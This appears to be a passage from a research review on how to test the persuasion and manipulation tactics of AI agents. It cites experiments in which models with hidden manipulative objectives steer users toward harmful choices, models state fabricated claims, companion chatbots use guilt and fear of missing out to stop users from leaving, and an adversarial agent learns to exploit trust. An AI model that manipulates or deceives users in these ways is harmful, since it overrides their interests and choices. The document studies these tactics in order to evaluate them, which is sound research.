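In these experiments, a "fact" is any checkable claim, true or false. Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

Accuracy usually fell where persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Selection by the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. In the conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, the agent made 22 claims on average, and about 30% of them (roughly six or seven) were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the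 average conversation.

The falsehoods may have helped to persuade people, or they may have been a side effect of making so many claims. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts, which suggests the falsehoods were a side effect. But the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so researchers can learn little from this experiment about whether an agent would be more persuasive if it lied much more often.

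Giving facts looks like a benign tactic in the experiments on conspiracy theories, but in the political experiments it came with more false claims. Coders who label this tactic therefore also need to record whether the claims are true.

### Hidden goals with and without named tactics

An AI agent with a hidden objective may not need to be given psychological tactics to influence people. In an experiment by Sabour et al. (2025), as summarised by Shen and colleagues, people made financial and emotional decisions with an AI agent's help. Participants whose agent had a hidden manipulative objective shifted towards harmful options. An agent given only the hidden objective was nearly as effective as one also given explicit psychological tactics.

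Sabour's comparison can't show that the named tactics added little unless the agent that wasn't given them behaved differently. A language model steering a user toward the worse investment can exaggerate its returns or invent a deadline without being told to, and Akbulut and colleagues' model also used some manipulative tactics unprompted. If both of Sabour's agents used similar tactics, the comparison shows that the instructions were unnecessary, but the tactics themselves may have been very effective. A delivery check on the two sets of conversations would show whether the agents' tactics differed.

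Shen and colleagues ran a related experiment in which 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for advice on subjects such as money, health and loneliness. They randomized whether the chatbot had a hidden incentive, whether that incentive was harmful or good for the user, and whether the chatbot had personal details about them. But chatbots with an incentive also received hints about manipulative tactics, so the design can't separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of the hints.

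They also applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the conversations. The scores from these methods didn't correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. The detected tactics may not work, the chatbot may have used more of them on people who resisted, or the methods may have mislabelled the text. Measuring the size of the shift without its direction also adds noise, because people's ratings change a little even when nobody is trying to influence them. The result is a good reason not to use a manipulation detector to predict harm, but it doesn't estimate any tactic's effect.

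### Six ways to stop someone leaving

In 2025, marketing researchers came closest to the full process of finding tactics in chatbot transcripts and then testing them on people. They studied what chatbots in AI companion apps wrote when a user said goodbye. These apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and their makers benefit when users stay.

To collect the transcripts, the researchers had a GPT model play the user in 200 conversations with the chatbot on each of six apps. In each conversation, the model exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers read the 1,200 replies to the farewells and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

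Agreement between the two coders was very high, with an alpha of 0.91 to 0.99 in the five apps where they found manipulation. They found none in the sixth, Flourish, so its reported alpha of 1 is uninformative. Farewells are short and often blatant, so they are easier to label than subtle hints in long conversations. But the coders were authors who had helped devise the categories, and they dropped the few replies they disagreed on. People working only from the written definitions might have agreed less.

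Excluding Flourish, which focuses on mental health, 37.4% of the replies contained at least one of the tactics. The share ranged from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz.

The researchers then tested five of the six tactics on 1,161 people. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4 and then said goodbye. The chatbot was randomly assigned to reply with an ordinary goodbye or with one of the tactics, using wording taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated, from 0 to 100, whether they would stop using such an app.

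| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
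| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The experiments did not test the sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, which appeared in 3% of the manipulative replies. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies contained two tactics.

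All five tactics kept people chatting significantly longer than an ordinary goodbye did, but the most common tactic was one of the weakest. Fear of missing out appeared in only 16% of the manipulative replies, so an auditor who ranked the tactics by frequency would put it near the bottom. Yet it would produce nearly 40% of the extra messages if the tactics worked as well in the apps as in the experiment.

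A further experiment with 1,160 people compared appeals to fear of missing out with an ordinary goodbye after 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The tactic worked about equally well after both lengths of chat, so it doesn't seem to depend on long acquaintance, though 15 minutes is very short compared with months of use.

#### What the replies had in common

The comparison with an ordinary goodbye probably overstates how much of the effect comes from manipulation. "Goodbye and take care" closes the conversation, while each of the other replies leaves something to answer. If a chatbot says it has one more thing to say, a curious person has to send at least one message to find out what it is. Comparing the manipulative replies with a harmless one that also invites an answer, such as "Take care! What are you doing this evening?", would better isolate the effect of the tactic.

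Each tactic also had only one wording, and the live chatbot could keep pressuring participants after its first reply. It later asked one participant, "Don't I matter to you at all?" The experiment therefore tests a fixed opening together with whatever followed it.

The reply labelled emotional neglect comes closest to a randomized test of guilt in these experiments. It quadrupled the number of messages, but participants' ratings of how guilty they felt did not explain the increase. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five tactics. The researchers collected these ratings after the conversation, so the explanations are less certain than the effects.

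#### The cost to the company

Some of the tactics would probably harm the company that used them. Physical restraint and emotional neglect raised people's intention to stop using the app by more than 20 points, and made them more inclined to criticise it to others and to think that the company deserved a lawsuit. Pressure to respond also made people more inclined to leave and to criticise the app, but not to think that the company deserved a lawsuit.

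Fear of missing out did not significantly increase any of these negative reactions, although people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company that cared only about retention would therefore have good reason to use it, and regulators would get little warning from user complaints. However, participants were reacting to an imaginary app after a single exchange, and someone who meets the same tactic every evening may become less tolerant of it.

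### Belief change and continued engagement

The two outcomes measure different kinds of influence. A belief rating shows what someone is willing to report just after a conversation, which can partly reflect politeness. Some of the change in belief also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on their opinions remained.

Continued chatting is a behavior, so measuring it doesn't depend on honest answers, but it is harder to interpret. Among the people who kept writing after a manipulative farewell, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and more than two-fifths replied with polite phrases. The tactics delayed them without changing what they wanted. Extra messages can even be a sign of annoyance. One participant replied "weirdo..." after the chatbot virtually grabbed their arm.

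A tactic's rank can therefore depend on the outcome measured. Facts did best at changing political opinions, and a promise of one more thing did best at delaying people's exit from a chat. None of these experiments tested whether the promise changes beliefs or whether a well-sourced argument keeps people from logging off. For a trained agent, the most useful outcome to measure is usually the one closest to its reward. A trial of an agent trained to obtain donations would measure donations, and a trial of one trained on length of use would measure how long people stay. Researchers may also need to measure harm separately, since neither a donation nor a longer chat shows whether the person regrets it.

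None of these experiments tested separate tactics taken from an agent trained on simulated users. Hackenburg and colleagues optimized their agents with data from people and varied instructions taken mostly from theory. The companion-app researchers took their tactics from transcripts they collected with a simulated user, but they had no access to the training of the apps' models and no earlier versions to compare. In several apps, they talked with popular characters selected at random, so a possessive reply may have come from a character's script rather than from training.

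## What is lost when tactics are taken out of the policy

A trained agent's success may depend less on its tactics than on how it chooses whom to use them on, when, and in what order. A trial that sends everyone the same message at the same point removes those choices. Each tactic could then look weak by itself, even if the agent that combines them raises a lot of money. This is the most serious objection to testing tactics separately, but researchers can check how far it applies to a particular agent.

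### Predicting the agent's result from its tactics

The check is to predict the agent's result from the results for its tactics, and then run the agent on people to see whether it does better or worse. The prediction is

$$\hat{Y} = \sum_c P(c)\,\bar{Y}(c),$$

where $c$ is a combination of tactics, $P(c)$ is the share of the agent's conversations that contain it, and $\bar{Y}(c)$ is the percentage of people who donated when researchers assigned them that combination.

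Suppose the invented fundraising agent always gives facts about impact and uses guilt in 80% of its conversations. It adds the matching pledge to half of the conversations with guilt and to all of those without it. The donation rates come from the invented trial of all eight versions of the request:

| Combination | Share of conversations | Donated in the trial | Contribution to the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
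| Guilt and facts | 40% | 44% | 17.6 |
| Guilt, pledge and facts | 40% | 46% | 18.4 |
| Pledge and facts | 20% | 60% | 12.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 48.0 |

If 56% of people donate in the whole-policy replay, that is 8 points more than the 48% predicted from the separate tactics. A plain request persuaded 40%, so the separate tactics would explain only half of the agent's 16-point advantage over it.

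The comparison is fair only if recruits from the same pool are randomly assigned to the live agent or to one of the fixed versions. The shares should come from the replay's own transcripts, because an agent may use its tactics at different rates with people than with simulated users. With 1,000 people in the replay and 500 for each fixed version, the gap is uncertain by about 4 points in either direction, so a gap of 8 points would be clear evidence but a gap of 3 would not.

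Confounding does less damage here than in a comparison of transcripts with and without guilt. The replay's average includes everyone, willing or reluctant, so it doesn't matter that the agent uses guilt mostly on reluctant people, as long as guilt moves everyone equally. Let $T_i$ be 1 if the agent uses a tactic on person $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\tau_i$ be the tactic's effect on that person. Targeting then adds

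$$E[T_i\tau_i] - E[T_i]\,E[\tau_i] = \text{Cov}(T_i, \tau_i)$$

to the agent's result. This covariance is positive only if the agent tends to pick people on whom the tactic works better than average. It is negative if the agent picks badly, which could easily happen when it learned to pick from simulated users.

### What a gap can mean

A gap may come from targeting, but the agent may also word its appeals better than the researchers did or use a tactic that the codebook leaves out. Researchers can largely rule out wording by building the fixed versions from the agent's own messages. They can look for missed tactics by reading the conversations that succeeded despite a low predicted chance of success. A gap near zero isn't conclusive either, since clumsy wording could offset the benefit of good timing.

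Some tactics depend on the order of requests, such as door-in-the-face, where a smaller request follows a large one. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that controls in the original experiment on people showed the tactic works only if the person refuses the large request and the same requester then appears to concede. A researcher who extracts the smaller request and sends it alone is therefore no longer using the tactic.

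Timing is harder to study, because people's views may stop changing before a conversation ends. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had people rate a claim after every message from GPT-5, which argued against their initial view. Of the 84 conversations in this analysis, 44 barely changed the person's view. In the other 40, people shifted substantially early on and then drifted part of the way back. If that pattern is general, a tactic has less opportunity to change someone's view in the fourth message than in the first. The sample is small, though, and asking for a rating after every message may itself have made people's answers more stable.

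An agent may also learn the wrong timing from simulated users. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) located persuasion within conversations by using small classifiers on a language model's internal activity. Persuasive cues clustered around the middle of conversations between people, but in the last one or two turns of conversations that language models generated.

None of this proves that a fixed message loses most of an agent's effect. On conspiracy beliefs, a single message had most of the effect of a full conversation, but it was still partly tailored because it addressed the person's own reasons for the belief.

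### A large effect on a few people

Suppose guilt raises giving by 30 percentage points among 2% of people and has no effect on anyone else. If a trial used guilt on everyone in the treatment group, the average effect would be $0.02 \times 30 = 0.6$ points. To reliably detect a change from 40% to 40.6%, researchers would need about 105,000 people in each group. If they could recruit only people who respond to guilt, they would need about 40 in each group.

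The prediction is even less accurate if the agent uses guilt only on those people. The share of conversations with guilt times the average effect is $0.02 \times 0.6 = 0.012$ points, but the agent actually gains 0.6. An ordinary replay wouldn't reveal the problem either, because 0.6 points is far too small to notice in a trial with a few thousand people. Training can produce targeting this narrow, as it did in the agent that Williams and colleagues trained with 2% gameable users. Researchers therefore need to break down the replay by type of user.

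Studies disagree about how much targeting adds. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), messages tailored to people's personality or values can do better than generic ones, but other large studies found that tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) found that no tactic was best in every context, and that training a model to choose among them made it more persuasive. The listeners in that study were also language models, like the users the agent trains on, so people may respond differently.

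### Agents trained on a model of human choice

The best case for replay comes from simple games with no conversation. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a game, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent, which they call an adversary, to steer that network. They then ran the adversary on new people. The network served as a simulated user, and because it had learned from records of people playing the same game, it was better grounded than a language model with a character description.

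In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. The adversary assigned the rewards to steer people toward one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 to each square, so it could control only their timing. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. In simulation, the figure had been 76.4%.

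A coder who counted the rewards would have found no difference between the squares. The adversary made the target's rewards available when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one, so most of those went unseen. A prediction based only on reward counts would have been 50%, and the 20-point gap would have come entirely from timing.

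Some of that advantage might survive in a schedule fixed in advance. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* optimised fixed schedules for the same game in simulations, and the best one made a simple simulated learner choose the target 64% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, which reacted to each choice, reached 73.4% with the same kind of learner. These figures suggest that order alone provided about 14 of the 23 points above chance and that reacting to the learner provided the other 9. This division is rough because the two teams used different methods, and neither figure comes from people.

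In another game, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary chose the order of the shapes without seeing how anyone responded. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. Nothing is lost by taking the order out of the adversary, because anyone could write it down and use it with new participants.

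The last game shows how one action can serve different purposes. Over ten rounds, each participant could invest up to 20 units, the experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the final round. It earned significantly more than one trained to equalise the players' earnings. A trial of generous repayments alone would probably find, correctly, that they encourage investment. But the repayments would look like a cooperative habit, even though this adversary used them to prepare people for exploitation.

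The stakes in these games were tiny, about a cent per reward, and nobody had to be persuaded to do anything. The games show that an agent can learn an effective order from a model of people, but not that order matters as much in a request for a donation. The agent also needs an accurate model. When Dezfouli and colleagues ran the adversary trained on the simple learner against the network trained on human choices, it achieved only 58.1%.

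### Residents who reacted differently in simulation

In *DiPS*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026) studied an AI fire service operator that tries to persuade a resident to flee a wildfire, a case in which choosing the right approach for each person might matter a great deal. Before each message, their system, also called DiPS, chooses a persuasion style, such as empathetic or directive, based on what the resident has recently said. They compared it with a plain language model and with a model that could look up examples from earlier conversations. A language model played the residents in one experiment, and people played them in another.

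| Residents who agreed to leave | Plain model | Model with examples | DiPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, average of nine characters | 81% | 78% | 63% |
| Human, average of nine characters | 74% | 68% | 79% |
| Mary, simulated | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Mary, played by people | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Bob, simulated | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Bob, played by people | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

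Mary is 77 and lives alone with her dog, and Bob is a young man who doesn't want to interrupt his work. DiPS was the worst choice for both in simulation, but with people it was the best for Mary and tied for the best for Bob. An agent that had learned from the simulated Mary would have avoided DiPS, even though it worked on nearly everyone who played her.

These reversals rest on very few conversations, and with nine characters and three methods, a few large swings could be due to chance. DiPS's overall lead with people is also fragile. The percentages in the table weight each character equally, but in raw counts DiPS persuaded 44 of 54 people and the plain model 42. The participants were also playing roles, with no real homes at risk. The results are a good reason to distrust targeting learned in simulation, but they are weak evidence about which method is better.

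Zhang and colleagues then revised the simulated residents and measured more directly how much the choice of style matters. DiPS now succeeded in 92% of conversations. The system succeeded in 78% when it picked from the same styles at random before each message, and in 51% when it used one unsuitable style throughout. Choosing the style well therefore seems to add 14 percentage points over choosing at random. However, the revised residents insisted on specific things, such as a transport plan, which favours an operator that tailors its approach. Even so, the plain model reached 88%. The researchers haven't repeated this version with people.

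The simulator can also change which agent looks best. Moore and colleagues tested six persuaders, one of which only repeated that the claim was true or false. That persuader ranked first or second when the simulated listener was an ordinary language model, and last when the listener had an explicit network of beliefs that each argument could change. An agent trained on the ordinary listener might learn to repeat itself, and that tactic could then do much worse on people than it did in simulation.

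### Designs between a fixed message and a full replay

Researchers don't have to choose between a single fixed message and the whole agent. Several designs keep part of what the agent does:

| Design | What it recovers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the tactic at each turn | The tactic's effect at particular moments in a live conversation | The result applies only to the moments at which chance decided |
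| Assign whole sequences | The effect of order | The sequences multiply quickly and may not fit the person's replies |
| Remove one tactic from the live agent | What the tactic contributes where the agent chooses to use it | The agent may substitute another tactic, and rare tactics need huge samples |
| Recruit the type of user the agent targets | The effect on the people who matter most | Researchers must identify them, and some shouldn't be recruited |

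#### Randomising at each turn

Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, set out what researchers can learn by randomising within a conversation. Let $H_{it}$ be everything person $i$ and the agent have written before turn $t$, and let $Q_{it}$ be 1 if chance is going to decide the agent's next message. For a message $a$ with guilt and a message $a'$ without it, the design estimates

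$$E[Y_i(H_{it}, a) - Y_i(H_{it}, a') \mid Q_{it} = 1].$$

The condition $Q_{it} = 1$ makes this a local effect. If researchers randomise guilt only after a refusal, they don't learn what effect it has in an opening message.

Researchers can make use of this limitation by randomising only when the agent is about to use guilt. Whenever its draft contains guilt, they randomly send the person either the draft or a version without the guilt. The trial then measures the tactic on the people and at the moments the agent selected. If the agent uses guilt on 2% of people and this raises their giving by 30 points, researchers would need about 80 such cases, or roughly 4,000 conversations. That is a lot, but far fewer than a trial with 105,000 people in each group would require. The program that detects guilt in the drafts has to be reliable, because every appeal it misses is sent without being randomised.

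#### When earlier tactics change the listener

Suppose researchers randomise whether an agent makes a guilt appeal after each refusal. At the second refusal, the appeal raises giving by 4 points among people who haven't heard one before and lowers it by 10 among those who have. If half have heard one, the average effect is −3 points, which would wrongly suggest that guilt lowers giving even for an agent that never uses it twice. Researchers should therefore report the results separately for each history of earlier appeals.

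Even then, the 14-point difference doesn't show that repetition caused the harm. Guilt after the first refusal may already have persuaded the more willing people, leaving a more stubborn group to refuse again. To measure the effect of repetition, researchers have to assign whole sequences at the start and count everyone in the results, including people who agreed early.

An earlier message can also change what a later one means. As Fresh and Shin point out, "I understand your concern" may sound sincere after a respectful exchange and patronising after several dismissive replies. Few conversations are alike, so researchers have to group them by a simpler feature, such as how many times the person has refused. That works only if the differences they ignore don't change the tactic's effect much.

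#### Assigning sequences and borrowing them

Three tactics can appear in six orders and five tactics in 120, so researchers can usually test only the orders that the agent favours. A fixed sequence also can't time each tactic to suit the person's responses. For example, door-in-the-face follows a large request with a small one after the person refuses, so it can't be completed with someone who accepts the large request. It is better to assign a rule, such as "ask for 50 dollars, and after a refusal ask for 5", and to include the people who never trigger the second request in the results.

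Conditional rules can preserve some of an agent's responsiveness in readable form. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes one for a game in which people choose between two squares. The algorithm gave people rewards in a regular pattern with growing intervals when they chose the target square, and suspended the pattern when they chose the other. A codebook could include such rules as tactics, for instance "uses guilt only after the person mentions their children".

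Researchers can also compare participants who talk to the live agent with participants who each receive the sequence of tactics that the agent chose for someone else. Both groups receive the same tactics in the same orders equally often, but the agent adapts the sequence to the participant only in the first group. If the live agent's effect is 6 points larger, the match between person and sequence is probably responsible, provided that a delivery check finds the wording equally good in both groups. Choosing tactics at random gives a less precise comparison because it disrupts the order as well as the match.

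#### Working with the live agent and its targets

Removing a tactic from the live agent leaves the agent's other choices in place. However, the effects found by removing each tactic in turn may not add up to the agent's total effect. If guilt works only after facts, removing either tactic loses the gain from guilt, and adding the two losses counts that gain twice.

Recruiting the people an agent targets avoids diluting the effect, but finding 80 people of a type that makes up 2% of the population means screening about 4,000. Answers to a screening question may also match the simulated trait poorly. A person who reports relying on chatbots isn't necessarily as easy to sway as a simulated user described as gullible. And lonely or dependent people remain off limits, even if the agent targets them.

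### Why replay does not make separate tests unnecessary

A replay can't explain the live agent's success, so researchers shouldn't trust it alone, even if the agent beats the prediction by 8 points. Fresh and Shin also stress this limit.

Fresh and Shin's analysis also assumes that the agent stays the same throughout a trial, but an agent that runs on a commercial model may change when the developer updates the model. Retraining can change the agent's timing and targets even if it uses each tactic as often as before. In that case, a replay of the old version provides little evidence about the new one.

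To update the prediction for a new version of the agent, researchers can label its transcripts, replace the old shares $P(c)$ and recalculate it from the same human results. They can't update the gap this way, because it depends on how the new version orders, times and targets its tactics. A team that releases a new version every month could recalculate the prediction each time and run a replay whenever the agent's choice of users or moments has clearly changed. If the gap was large for the previous version, it would be unwise to rely on the prediction alone for the next.
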